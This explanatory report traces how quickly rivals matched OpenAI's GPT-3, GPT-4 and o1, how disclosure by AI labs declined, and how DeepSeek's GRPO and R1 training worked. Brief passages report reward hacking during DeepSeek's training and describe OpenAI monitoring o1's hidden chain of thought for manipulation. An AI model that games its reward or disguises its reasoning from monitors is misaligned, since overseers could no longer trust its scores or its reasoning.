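He also made rough guesses about the value of the details that developers disclosed. He estimated that knowing all the hyperparameters of a model like GPT-3 saves 8% of the compute needed to replicate it, with an interval from 1% to 20%. He also estimated that the lack of public training code delayed Meta by about two weeks and EleutherAI, an independent research group working mostly with donated computers, by about two months. If these guesses are right, hiding such details would have slowed poorer followers most and had little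 effect on OpenAI's strongest competitors.

### How far the GPT-3 case can be trusted

Cottier's figures come from a single family of models, trained to predict text and heavily dependent on compute. A method that needed a surprising idea but little compute might spread very differently. He also warns that many of his estimates could be wrong by a large factor.

The 23-month figure also depends on his strict definition of replication. OPT-175B only just qualified, because its accuracy on the 14 tests it shared with GPT-3 was about 2% lower, the largest gap the definition allows. With a slightly stricter threshold, nobody would have replicated GPT-3 by the end of 2022, even though nine other models of the same class had appeared.

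EleutherAI set out to replicate GPT-3, but its largest model had 20 billion parameters, and Cottier counts its GPT-NeoX project as an attempt that had not succeeded. A participant in EleutherAI objects that the group could have replicated GPT-3 but chose not to. If so, the 23 months partly measure how long it took for someone with the means to decide that an exact copy was worth making. The group may well have had the skill, but it is less clear that it had enough compute, because it relied on sponsors. Google's free access programme did not offer enough for a model of GPT-3's size, and the cloud company CoreWeave donated the compute for the 20-billion-parameter model.

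Cottier thinks that if OpenAI had published neither the scaling laws nor GPT-3, another developer would have discovered the scaling laws, or built a model as capable as GPT-3, about six months later, with a 90% interval from 1 to 18 months. This estimate is the most speculative, but also the most relevant to monopoly.

There is some evidence that others were close. Geoffrey Irving, who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, recalled that the people behind Gopher started scaling up language models soon after he arrived, and that GPT-3 gave the work there an extra push. But Cottier compared GPT-3 with earlier trends in training compute, asked a researcher in the field, and concluded that it had arrived about 11 months sooner than experts would have expected. It seems plausible that a secret could have lasted six months to a year, but for it to last much longer, DeepMind would have had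 to abandon a project it had already begun.

At the end of 2022, Cottier also predicted with 70% confidence that Google, DeepMind and OpenAI would, on average, publish their language-model results less openly than they had over the previous three years. He expected them to want to protect their technical lead and commercial secrets, attract less attention from regulators, and limit misuse. He was right within months, when OpenAI presented GPT-4 in March 2023 without disclosing its size, training data or training method. For every model in his study, by contrast, the developers had published the architecture, hyperparameters and training details, so the intervals of 7 and 23 months apply only to published methods.

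## GPT-4 and the retreat from publication, 2023–2026

OpenAI stopped publishing how it built its best model when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. Rivals still matched the original version's test scores in about a year, and Meta released an open-weight model of that standard after 16 months. The other leading laboratories have since become more secretive too, so outsiders often can't tell whether a leading model is ahead because of a better method or more compute.

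### What OpenAI withheld

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains pages of exam results but omits the model's architecture, including the number of parameters, as well as the hardware, training compute, data set construction and training method. OpenAI said it withheld these details because of competition and the safety implications of large models.

The "GPT-4 Technical Report" disclosed that GPT-4 was a Transformer, pretrained to predict the next token on public and licensed data. OpenAI then fine-tuned it by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's answers and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Rivals could have guessed all this. The report also disclosed that RLHF hardly changed the exam scores, which was more useful to them because it suggests that GPT-4's abilities came mainly from pretraining.

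The report is most informative about forecasting. OpenAI fitted a scaling law to the losses of smaller models:

*L(C) = aC^b + c*

*C* is compute and *c* is the unavoidable part of the loss. From models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. It also predicted part of the model's score on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions. Averaged over problems, the pass rate roughly followed

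*−log(pass rate) = αC^(−k)*

Suppose *k* is 0.2, an invented value. Using 1,000 times as much compute then divides the left side of the equation by 1,000^0.2, or about 4. If a small model solves a problem in 10% of attempts, the left side is 2.3 for that model and 0.58 for the larger one, which means the larger model has a pass rate of 56%. OpenAI showed these curves without their constants and gave compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers could see that the forecasts worked but not how large the training run was.

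OpenAI's staff revealed little more in person. Fortune (2023) reported that when someone asked how the company had made GPT-4 invent fewer facts, its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, replied, "We just teach it not to hallucinate." With so little disclosed, *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) could only speculate that GPT-4 resembled a mixture-of-experts model.

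### Matching GPT-4 without the recipe

GPT-4 was far ahead when it appeared. It answered 86.4% of MMLU's exam questions correctly, while the best language model from another developer had answered 70.7%. The table compares GPT-4 with later models, using each developer's own figures. All MMLU scores are for prompts that include five worked examples.

| Model | Developer | Announced | MMLU | HumanEval | Weights |
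|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 86.4% | 67.0% | Closed |
| Gemini Ultra | Google | December 2023 | 83.7% | 74.4% | Closed |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | March 2024 | 86.8% | 84.9% | Closed |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 87.3% | 89.0% | Open |

Google advertised an MMLU score of 90.0% for Gemini Ultra, but the model had to produce 32 answers to each question to reach it. Claude 3 Opus was the first of these rivals to match GPT-4 on both tests under similar conditions, a year after GPT-4's release. OpenAI's real lead was longer, because it had spent about six months fine-tuning GPT-4 before its release and had improved the model by the time Claude 3 appeared.

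The method was still secret. In May 2024 Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models gave GPT-4 a score of zero for disclosing even the size of its training data (*OpenAI*, 2024). Meta built Llama 3.1 as a conventional Transformer, in which all 405 billion parameters work on every token, and trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens using about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If GPT-4 really was a mixture-of-experts model, Meta matched its scores without using OpenAI's design.

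Secrecy doesn't seem to have gained OpenAI much time. An open replica of GPT-3, whose method OpenAI had published, took 23 months, while an open model as good as GPT-4 took 16. The two cases aren't equal, though, because in the meantime ChatGPT had shown how many people wanted such a product, and rivals were spending far more. They might have caught up with GPT-4 even sooner if OpenAI had published its method.

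### The "no moat" memo

In early April 2023, a few weeks after GPT-4's release, a senior Google engineer named Luke Sernau circulated an internal memo arguing that neither Google nor OpenAI could stay ahead, according to Fortune (2023). On May 4, Patel and Ahmad (2023) published a leaked copy for the consulting firm SemiAnalysis, in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, and said they disagreed with the memo. In business, a moat is a lasting advantage that keeps competitors out.

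Meta had announced a family of language models called LLaMA on February 24 without making the weights public. Within about a week someone leaked them, and hobbyists began to improve the models. Sernau's argument had four main premises:

- Free models were almost as good as Google's, and the gap was closing fast.
- Fine-tuning had become so cheap that many small improvements would outrun a few giant training runs.
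- Google could not keep its methods secret, because its researchers kept leaving for rivals.
- Customers would not pay for a restricted model if a free one was comparable.

He concluded that Google should publish the weights of some small models and profit from owning the platform others built on, as it had with Android and Chrome.

Fine-tuning was cheap because of a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Ordinary fine-tuning changes all the weights in a matrix *W*. LoRA leaves *W* alone and learns a correction, the product of two thin matrices:

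*W′ = W + BA*

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. If *B* is 4,096 by 8 and *A* is 8 by 4,096, together they contain 65,536 numbers, 1/256 as many. One person could train such a correction in hours on a single consumer graphics card and share it without sharing LLaMA itself.

Sernau had only weak evidence that free models had nearly caught up. Vicuna, a LLaMA variant that cost $300 to train, supposedly matched Google's chatbot Bard, but GPT-4 did the judging, and Sernau himself called the method suspect. People who compared Koala, which cost $100, with ChatGPT preferred Koala or had no preference more than half the time. Chatting is an easy test, though, and these comparisons did not show that a free model could match GPT-4.

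Open-weight models have nevertheless stayed close behind closed ones, nearly catching up each time before a closed laboratory releases something better. On September 1, 2026, closed models held the top four places on one index of test results and open-weight models the next four, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, estimates the lag at about four months.

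Giant training runs still outperform cheap fine-tuning. Meta, one of the world's richest companies, built the open model that matched GPT-4. Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models from 2025 and universities produced one, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and training compute has continued to rise. Small models have improved a lot, but some depend on large ones. Meta used its larger Muse Spark model to train the small Muse Glimmer models, according to Nolan's *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (2026).

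Sernau was more convincing about data. He noticed that small, carefully chosen data sets were giving good results, and the performance of later models supports this. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B has about one-ninetieth as many parameters as xAI's Grok 4 but performs comparably on several tests. Stanford HAI attributes this to cleaner and better-selected data.

Customers did pay for closed models. Meta gained influence by giving Llama away, but Nolan notes that its rivals earned more revenue by selling access to theirs. A lead of a few months is evidently worth money. The premise about departing staff is harder to check because outsiders rarely learn what a researcher took to a new employer. But if Google's managers had agreed that secrecy was futile, they would have had little reason to restrict publication two years later.

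As Sernau predicted, competitors soon reproduced most capabilities, but the leaders still had more to sell than he expected.

### Why companies had published at all

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom examined why companies give away valuable research. At the time, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online.

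Laboratories published partly to recruit. Researchers want to build a reputation, and the most capable young ones have the most to gain from showing what they can do, so a laboratory that forbids publication will struggle to hire them. Patents don't stop researchers from publishing, which fits Google's decision to patent the Transformer and publish it within a few weeks.

Research also helps a company learn from others, because people who do original work in a field are better able to understand and use their competitors' results. Economists call this absorptive capacity. A company may therefore pay for research even if it can't keep the findings to itself.

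A company can also profit from a published idea if it owns what economists call a complementary asset, something the idea makes more valuable. In Bostrom's example, a mining company that invents a way to reach difficult ore gains from its own deposits even if other companies copy the technique. Google was in this position when it released BERT, because it had its search engine and chips. Copying also takes time, so the originator has an effective monopoly for a while after publishing.

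### Openness, monopoly and the race

Bostrom expected openness to make monopoly less likely. If developers all have the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them can stay near the frontier. He thought a single company was more likely to get far ahead through a secret breakthrough than by controlling most of the world's computing power.

But a closer race leaves less time for safety. If a developer has finished an extremely capable system and needs six more months to make it safe, it can take that time and stay ahead with a two-year lead, but not with a three-month one. The same problem arises if a safe system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. The more competitors there are near the front, the more likely at least one is to go ahead without adequate safeguards.

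Bostrom also describes a case where openness would help a small group win. If enough hardware already exists and only one last idea is missing, a small team that finds it can combine it with everyone else's published work. If all research were secret, the team would have to make every earlier discovery itself, and large laboratories would have a much bigger advantage.

The incentive from complementary assets has probably changed most since 2017. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to the models themselves, and Google now competes with them through Gemini, so publishing how a model was made helps rivals make the same product. As training runs have become more expensive, even a short lead has become more valuable to a company that has to recover the cost.

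Researchers presumably still want a reputation, but working on a famous model may provide one, and very high pay can make up for a lack of papers. A company can also maintain its absorptive capacity by doing research in private and reading what others publish, as long as others keep publishing.

Computing power has also become a larger barrier. In 2017 Bostrom described it as fairly widely distributed, but few organisations can now pay to train a leading model. Publishing a method would therefore do less to prevent a monopoly today, though it would still help rivals with enough money to use it.

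### DeepMind's embargo

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules on publication. According to *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), a summary of that report, DeepMind now held back certain papers for six months and required researchers to get several approvals before publishing. Three former DeepMind scientists said the company was reluctant to release studies that could help competitors or make Gemini look weaker than rival models. DeepMind defended the changes, saying it remained committed to advancing AI research while balancing strategic and competitive interests.

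The newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, found it hard to imagine that under the new rules DeepMind would as readily release a project like AlphaFold, its program for predicting protein structures. The approvals might well discourage such releases. A six-month delay alone would have harmed biologists much less than not getting AlphaFold at all.

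A six-month embargo is short compared with the 3.3 years that science most often took to pass between firms in the citation study of older industries. But it is longer than the four months by which open models now trail closed ones, so rivals may already have matched the model that first used a method by the time the paper appears. DeepMind had delayed results before, waiting a year to announce Gopher, but the new rules made delay routine.

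### Measuring the decline in disclosure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company discloses its training compute. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compares three editions of the index.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Source of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Public documents |
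| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | Reports submitted by the companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | Company reports, and the researchers' own searches for six companies |

These averages exaggerate both the improvement and the decline. Much of the rise in 2024 came from letting companies disclose new facts in the reports they submitted. In 2025 the researchers revised the questions and added companies such as xAI, which scored only 14. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) notes that several of the questions became harder to satisfy.

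Results for individual companies are more informative. From 2024 to 2025 Mistral's score fell by 37 points, Meta's by 29, OpenAI's by 14, Google's by 6, Anthropic's by 5 and Amazon's by 2. Harder questions could easily explain the small declines but probably not the largest. Rankings are less sensitive to changes in the questions, because every company faces the same ones in a given year. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to fifth.

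Some companies also stopped disclosing information they had previously shared. AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that training its model took 6 × 10^23 FLOP, but in 2025 it did not disclose its training compute, although it was one of the most transparent companies overall. The index covers some matters that have little to do with copying a model, such as usage policies. Training data and compute, which matter a great deal to a rival, were among the topics companies disclosed least about. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, which makes it harder to judge when one model has truly matched another.

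Stanford HAI's figures suggest that disclosure has fallen. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without training code and only four with open-source code. In 2020 the two groups were about equal. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped giving parameter counts and data sizes for several of their largest models, and by 2026 laboratories were also keeping some of their strongest models from the public.

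The missing compute figures make a private lead especially hard to measure. *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) includes a timeline of leading models, and no company has reported the training compute of any of them. Almost all of those from the past year lack even an outside estimate. The estimates that do exist can be wrong by a factor of 30 or more, which is several times the gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for the Transformer. A laboratory could have a secret method as valuable as the Transformer, and outsiders might mistake its effect for a larger training run.

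In *AI leaders say they want transparency*, Bachler (2026) argues that companies should publish these figures so that the public can judge how fast AI might advance. Shortages of chips and electricity could slow progress if it comes mainly from compute, but they matter less if it comes mainly from know-how.

### Meta's reversals and China's open models

After keeping its best-known models open for several years, Meta introduced a closed model, Muse Spark, on April 8, 2026. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called this a pivot from the company's open-source strategy. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had promised that the Muse family would also include open models.

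In August Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters, under a licence that allows almost any use. Patience (2026) noted in *Meta Reopens Its Models* that Meta also promised to publish the weights of its most advanced model, Muse Spark 1.2, only five days after launching it as a closed model. Zuckerberg argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. Nolan also suggests a commercial motive, since Meta's recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. A company that is behind has less to lose by giving its model away and can win users and influence.

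Chinese laboratories have published many of the details that American companies now withhold. In December 2024, DeepSeek published a report on its V3 model that gave the number of parameters (671 billion, of which 37 billion are used for each token), the amount of training text (14.8 trillion tokens) and the chip hours. The next month, it published a detailed paper on its reasoning model, R1.

Yet DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta averaged only 30 on the 2025 transparency index. The index covers much more than architecture, including where the data came from and how people use the model. None of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla examined included the full data recipe. Anyone can download such a model and copy its architecture, but a rival that wants to train a better one still has to prepare its own data. Patel and Han's experiments with small models suggest that the data recipe may be a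 more valuable secret than the architecture.

### The cases for secrecy and openness

OpenAI's two reasons for withholding GPT-4's details, safety and competition, are hard to separate because both favour secrecy. The safety case is serious, because a published method can help people misuse AI and, on Bostrom's argument, shorten the lead that a careful developer needs in order to slow down. There is also an economic case, because a company that can't profit from a discovery has less reason to pay for the research.

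The safety argument for secrecy is weaker for some of what companies withhold. For example, no one could build a weapon, or even train a model, just from knowing how much compute a company used in training. But publishing that figure could still intensify the race. Rivals learned from GPT-3 that scale was worth paying for, and they might learn from the compute figure for a much better model how much more to spend.

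Advocates of openness argue that secrecy also makes AI less safe. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, an essay from 2026, accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, but argues that medicine and aviation became safer because many people could find mistakes and challenge assumptions. The essay calls for a shared research centre with enough compute to work at the frontier, since universities can no longer afford to. It concedes that even a well-funded centre would not match the largest companies' budgets.

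*Plan A*, a more radical proposal from the AI Futures Project, would have the United States and China regulate frontier AI jointly and let each other see all AI research. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, explains that everyone could see almost anything that one AI researcher could see, such as training code or a model's design. The two countries could then discuss dangerous work and agree to ban it. This would partly answer Bostrom's objection, because a developer that paused would have less reason to fear that a rival would rush ahead. But the plan depends on both governments keeping the agreement.

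Companies can also disclose more about their work without publishing their methods. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic reports how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. It also plans to give outside evaluators access to internal systems and data. Such disclosures could help governments and the public judge the risks while giving rivals little to copy.

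## Reasoning models: from OpenAI's o1 to DeepSeek-R1, 2024–2025

OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, on September 12, 2024, but did not publish its training method. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model with similar scores, and published a paper on how it had trained the model. Open models had taken 23 months to match GPT-3 and 16 months to match GPT-4. R1 matched o1 in a little over four months, although OpenAI had tried to hide how o1 worked.

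### What OpenAI disclosed and what it hid

A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before answering, in which it tries out steps and corrects mistakes. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison describes o1 as an extension of a trick from a May 2022 paper: telling a model to "think step by step".

According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI trained o1 to reason before answering by using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Accuracy kept rising with more of this training and with more time to think about each question. OpenAI showed both trends on AIME, a 15-problem exam for the best high-school mathematicians in the United States. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, solved 12% of the 2024 problems. o1 solved 74% on a single try and 83% when it gave the most common of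 64 answers. Customers at first got a weaker version, o1-preview, which solved 45%.

OpenAI did not disclose which problems it had trained on, how it had decided which answers to reward, or which algorithm it had used. It also hid the raw chain of thought from users, who saw only a summary written by the model. OpenAI cited safety, user experience and competitive advantage as its reasons. For safety, it wanted to be able to monitor the reasoning for signs of manipulation, which works only if nobody has trained the model to make its reasoning look acceptable. The competitive risk was that a rival could have trained its own model on the raw text. But OpenAI published a few chains of thought from o1-preview, so anyone could see what such reasoning looked like.

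### Rewards that a program can check

In RLHF, the reward usually comes from a reward model, a second network that learns to predict which answers people prefer. Its predictions contain errors, and the model being trained can learn to exploit these errors, which is called reward hacking. In one of DeepSeek's runs, the reward kept rising while the model got worse at programming contests.

Mathematics and programming allow a more reliable reward. A program can compare the model's final answer with the correct one, or run the model's code on a set of tests. The model gets 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, as Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* explains. Nobody has to judge the steps or write out a worked solution. The approach works only where a computer can check the result, so DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training questions.

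A single reward at the end of thousands of tokens doesn't show which of them helped. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), therefore trains another network, the value model, to predict the final reward from an unfinished answer. The value model is typically about as large as the main one, so it needs a lot of memory and computing power. Predicting the reward is also very hard if the main model may later retract what it has written.

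In February 2024, seven months before o1, DeepSeek introduced a simpler algorithm in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without the value model and compares answers to the same question with one another:

1. The model writes a group of *G* answers to a question.
2. A checker gives each answer *i* a reward, *r_i*.
3. The algorithm calculates each answer's advantage, *A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation*, using the rewards in the group.
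4. It adjusts the weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are right. The mean reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. If seven of the eight were right, each right answer would have an advantage of only +0.38, and the wrong one would have −2.65. Rare successes on hard questions and rare failures on easy ones therefore affect training most. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the question.

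GRPO also limits how far one batch can change the model. It maximises the average over the group of

*min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i) − β D_KL*

where *ρ_i* is the probability of answer *i* under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. If *ε* is 0.2, for example, a right answer earns no further credit once it has become 20% more likely. *D_KL* measures how far the model has moved from an earlier copy of itself, and *β* sets the penalty for moving.

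GRPO's main advantage over PPO is that it uses fewer computing resources. When DeepSeek compared the two on mathematics problems, PPO did much worse at its default settings but came close to GRPO after the team tuned one setting. Tuning had likewise closed most of the gap between GAN losses. A rival that did not know about GRPO could have used PPO with more computing resources.

GRPO alone did not produce anything like o1. In *DeepSeekMath*, it raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on a set of competition problems from 46.8% to 51.7%. The rewards still came from a trained reward model, according to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025).

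### From R1-Zero to R1

DeepSeek then combined GRPO with checkable rewards and a much larger model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an experiment called R1-Zero, in which the team took the base version of DeepSeek-V3, which had only been pretrained, and gave it no worked examples of reasoning. They prompted the model to write its reasoning between two markers and then give its answer. The model received one reward for a correct answer and another for following this format.

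In each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% with a majority vote. Its answers became much longer, and words such as "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common.

DeepSeek presents these habits as something the model developed by itself. That is broadly right, since nobody had given it examples to imitate, but a higher limit on answer length and V3's pretraining text probably helped. At step 8,200 the team doubled the maximum answer length, and both the score and the typical length jumped. The word "wait" also became frequent around then. V3's pretraining text had contained a lot of mathematics and code, including worked reasoning.

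R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to V3's base model and trained it in four stages. The table shows the results on AIME and on AlpacaEval 2.0, which gives models open-ended requests and measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers.

| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 24.7 |
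| R1, stage 1 | Fine-tuning on thousands of readable examples of reasoning | 59.0 | 50.1 |
| R1, stage 2 | Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, plus a reward for keeping to one language | 74.0 | 55.8 |
| R1, stage 3 | Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, three quarters of them reasoning | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1, stage 4 | Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards and reward models | 79.8 | 87.6 |

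DeepSeek left the reward models until last because they are easier to exploit. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) adds that preference rewards become practical only once the model can reason well. Even then, DeepSeek used them for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps.

R1 scored only two points higher on AIME than R1-Zero. Nearly all of its mathematical ability could therefore come from the simplest part of its training, with the other stages mainly making the model more pleasant to use. If o1 worked in a similar way, the method OpenAI was keeping secret could be described in a few sentences.

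### How close R1 came to o1

The scores for o1-preview and o1 are OpenAI's own. DeepSeek copied the December figures from OpenAI's reports because it could not easily use o1 from mainland China.

| Test | o1-preview (September 2024) | o1 (December 2024) | R1 (January 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 44.6% | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 73.3% | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 1,258 | 2,061 | 2,029 |
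| MMLU | 90.8% | 91.8% | 90.8% |

R1 matched o1 in mathematics and contest programming, where checkable rewards work best. It was clearly behind in other areas, scoring 30.1% to o1's 47.0% on a test of obscure facts and 53.3% to 61.7% on a test of editing code. Memorised answers don't explain the mathematics scores, because R1 also solved 75% of the problems on AIME 2025, an exam held after its training, compared with 80% for o1.

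Earlier models had matched OpenAI's in narrower areas. In November 2024, about ten weeks after o1-preview was released, DeepSeek showed an early reasoning model that did better than o1-preview in mathematics. The same month, Alibaba released the weights of QwQ-32B-Preview, which scored 50.0% on AIME, above o1-preview, but only 54.5% on GPQA Diamond.

OpenAI had o1 working before announcing it, so its lead in development was longer than four months. It had also presented o1's successor, o3, in December 2024, so R1 ended OpenAI's exclusive hold on the method but not its lead in capability. Still, Mansfield found that rivals in older industries took about a year to learn how a new product worked, and DeepSeek built an equivalent of o1 in much less time.

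### What the $294,000 paid for

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues) appeared in the peer-reviewed journal Nature in September 2025. Its supplement gives the cost of training as $294,000, based on 147,000 hours on NVIDIA's H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The total includes $202,000 for R1-Zero, $10,000 for producing fine-tuning data and $82,000 for R1.

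The sum leaves out salaries, trial runs on a smaller model, failed approaches and the base model, which cost about $6 million, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. For GPT-3 and OPT-175B, Cottier estimated that experiments and failures brought total compute to roughly four times that of the final run. The same ratio would put R1's reasoning training at a little over $1 million, though a team developing a new method may well have more failures.

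A few million dollars is little to a company that already has a strong base model, so secrecy was OpenAI's main protection against such companies. Laboratories without a strong base model would have struggled even if they had known the method. When DeepSeek first tried it on models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, their AIME scores didn't improve meaningfully, because the models started to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. Models of 32 billion parameters and more did improve. As with the Transformer, a small laboratory could have tried the method and concluded that it didn't work.

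### Did DeepSeek find the method itself?

DeepSeek had GRPO, one of the main methods behind R1, before o1 appeared. The credits in *DeepSeek-R1* name Junxiao Song as the person who proposed GRPO and introduced rule-based rewards for mathematics, but they don't give a date for the rewards.

Other groups were working on the same idea. In November 2024 the Allen Institute for AI released Tülu 3, a family of open models whose last stage of training was "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". *Tulu 3* (2024) came with all the data, code and recipes. The models competed with GPT-4o mini rather than o1, but the central idea was now public. The Chinese company Moonshot AI posted a paper on its own reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, in the same week as the R1 paper, so neither company can have learned the method from the other's paper. Like DeepSeek, Moonshot did without a value model, and it reported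 77.5% on AIME.

Mark Chen, a research leader at OpenAI, congratulated DeepSeek in a post on X in January 2025 and wrote that it had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. His statement is strong evidence that it had, because he knew how o1 worked and OpenAI had little to gain from the admission.

That same week, however, OpenAI told the Financial Times it had proof that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, a practice called distillation, according to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work*. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, spoke of "substantial evidence" but gave no details, according to Fortune (2025). AP News' *Did DeepSeek copy ChatGPT to make new AI chatbot?* (2025) noted that OpenAI had not disclosed specific evidence either. The accusation grew into a wider dispute in 2026.

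DeepSeek told the referees of its Nature paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, Scientific American reported. DeepSeek acknowledged that V3's pretraining text came from the web, where some pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. V3's pretraining data ended in July 2024, before OpenAI released o1, so those answers came from earlier models.

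The supplement also describes a test on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, too early for it to have learned from o1's outputs. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 22.3% of AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. This shows that the method works without help from o1, but not what went into R1, which scored much higher, at 79.8%.

Outsiders can't determine whether DeepSeek used OpenAI examples in training, because DeepSeek has not published its training data. The post *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover of Nature?* criticizes the study for this lack of openness and for being hard to reproduce. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper, told Scientific American that he could not be completely sure DeepSeek had used no OpenAI examples, but he thought other laboratories' replications showed that the recipe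 was probably good enough without them.

The strongest reason to believe DeepSeek is that OpenAI had hidden o1's raw reasoning, which a copier would most have wanted. Customers could collect only o1's answers and summaries. R1-Zero learned from its own attempts and from known solutions, so copied text had no obvious role in that part of the training. Copying could have improved the base model or the later fine-tuning examples, but it would not have taught DeepSeek the method.

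### What the announcement gave away

DeepSeek's work was not strictly an independent discovery, because the company had already learned from OpenAI's post. The first version of *DeepSeek-R1* said that no other method had matched o1's performance. In its post, OpenAI had told every rival that a language model could reach that level through reinforcement learning on chains of thought, and that performance improved steadily with more compute. A team whose first few experiments fail is much more likely to continue if it knows that someone else has succeeded.

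The announcement still left a lot to find out. DeepSeek tried two more complicated approaches and gave up both. One used a reward model to judge each step of the reasoning, but the team found it hard to define a step or to tell whether one was correct, and using the model led to reward hacking. The other was Monte Carlo tree search, which DeepMind's AlphaGo had used to play Go. It explores many possible continuations and follows the promising ones, but text allows vastly more continuations than a board game does. The value model meant to guide the search was also very hard to train. OpenAI's silence about such details presumably slowed DeepSeek, but DeepSeek could test ideas itself and drop the ones that failed.

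The hint may have saved about six months, as Cottier estimated for OpenAI's publications on GPT-3, but this is uncertain. Tülu 3 had many parts and appeared only ten weeks after o1, so much of the work on it had probably begun before o1 was released.

In the supplement, DeepSeek writes that it ran experiments on Qwen2-Math-7B "prior to the launch" of o1. If the phrase dates the experiments, DeepSeek was already training models with checkable rewards before OpenAI announced o1. But it may only mean that Alibaba had released the base model by then. Either way, DeepSeek must have done part of the testing later, since it reports scores on AIME 2025.

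The wait for a good enough base model also accounts for some of the four months. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. The final runs for R1-Zero and R1 took 198 hours and about 80 hours, less than twelve days in all. A company that already had a model as strong as V3 in September might have caught up sooner.

As with GPT-3, OpenAI could hardly have sold o1 without giving this hint. If a laboratory used such a model only for its own work, rivals would get no hint, and they might spend much longer on approaches that fail or might never start.

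### How others used the recipe

DeepSeek released R1 under the permissive MIT licence, along with the weights of R1-Zero and several smaller models. By September 2025, users had downloaded R1 10.9 million times from Hugging Face. Huan Sun of Ohio State University told Scientific American that almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning in language models might have drawn on R1 in some way.

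Much of this was incremental research. By May 2025, a survey had already covered the replication studies from R1's first 100 days. *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) cites that survey and DAPO, an open-source version of the training system. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses DAPO's variant of GRPO, which discards any group of answers that are all right or all wrong. It also removes the *D_KL* penalty and the format reward to let the model explore more freely.

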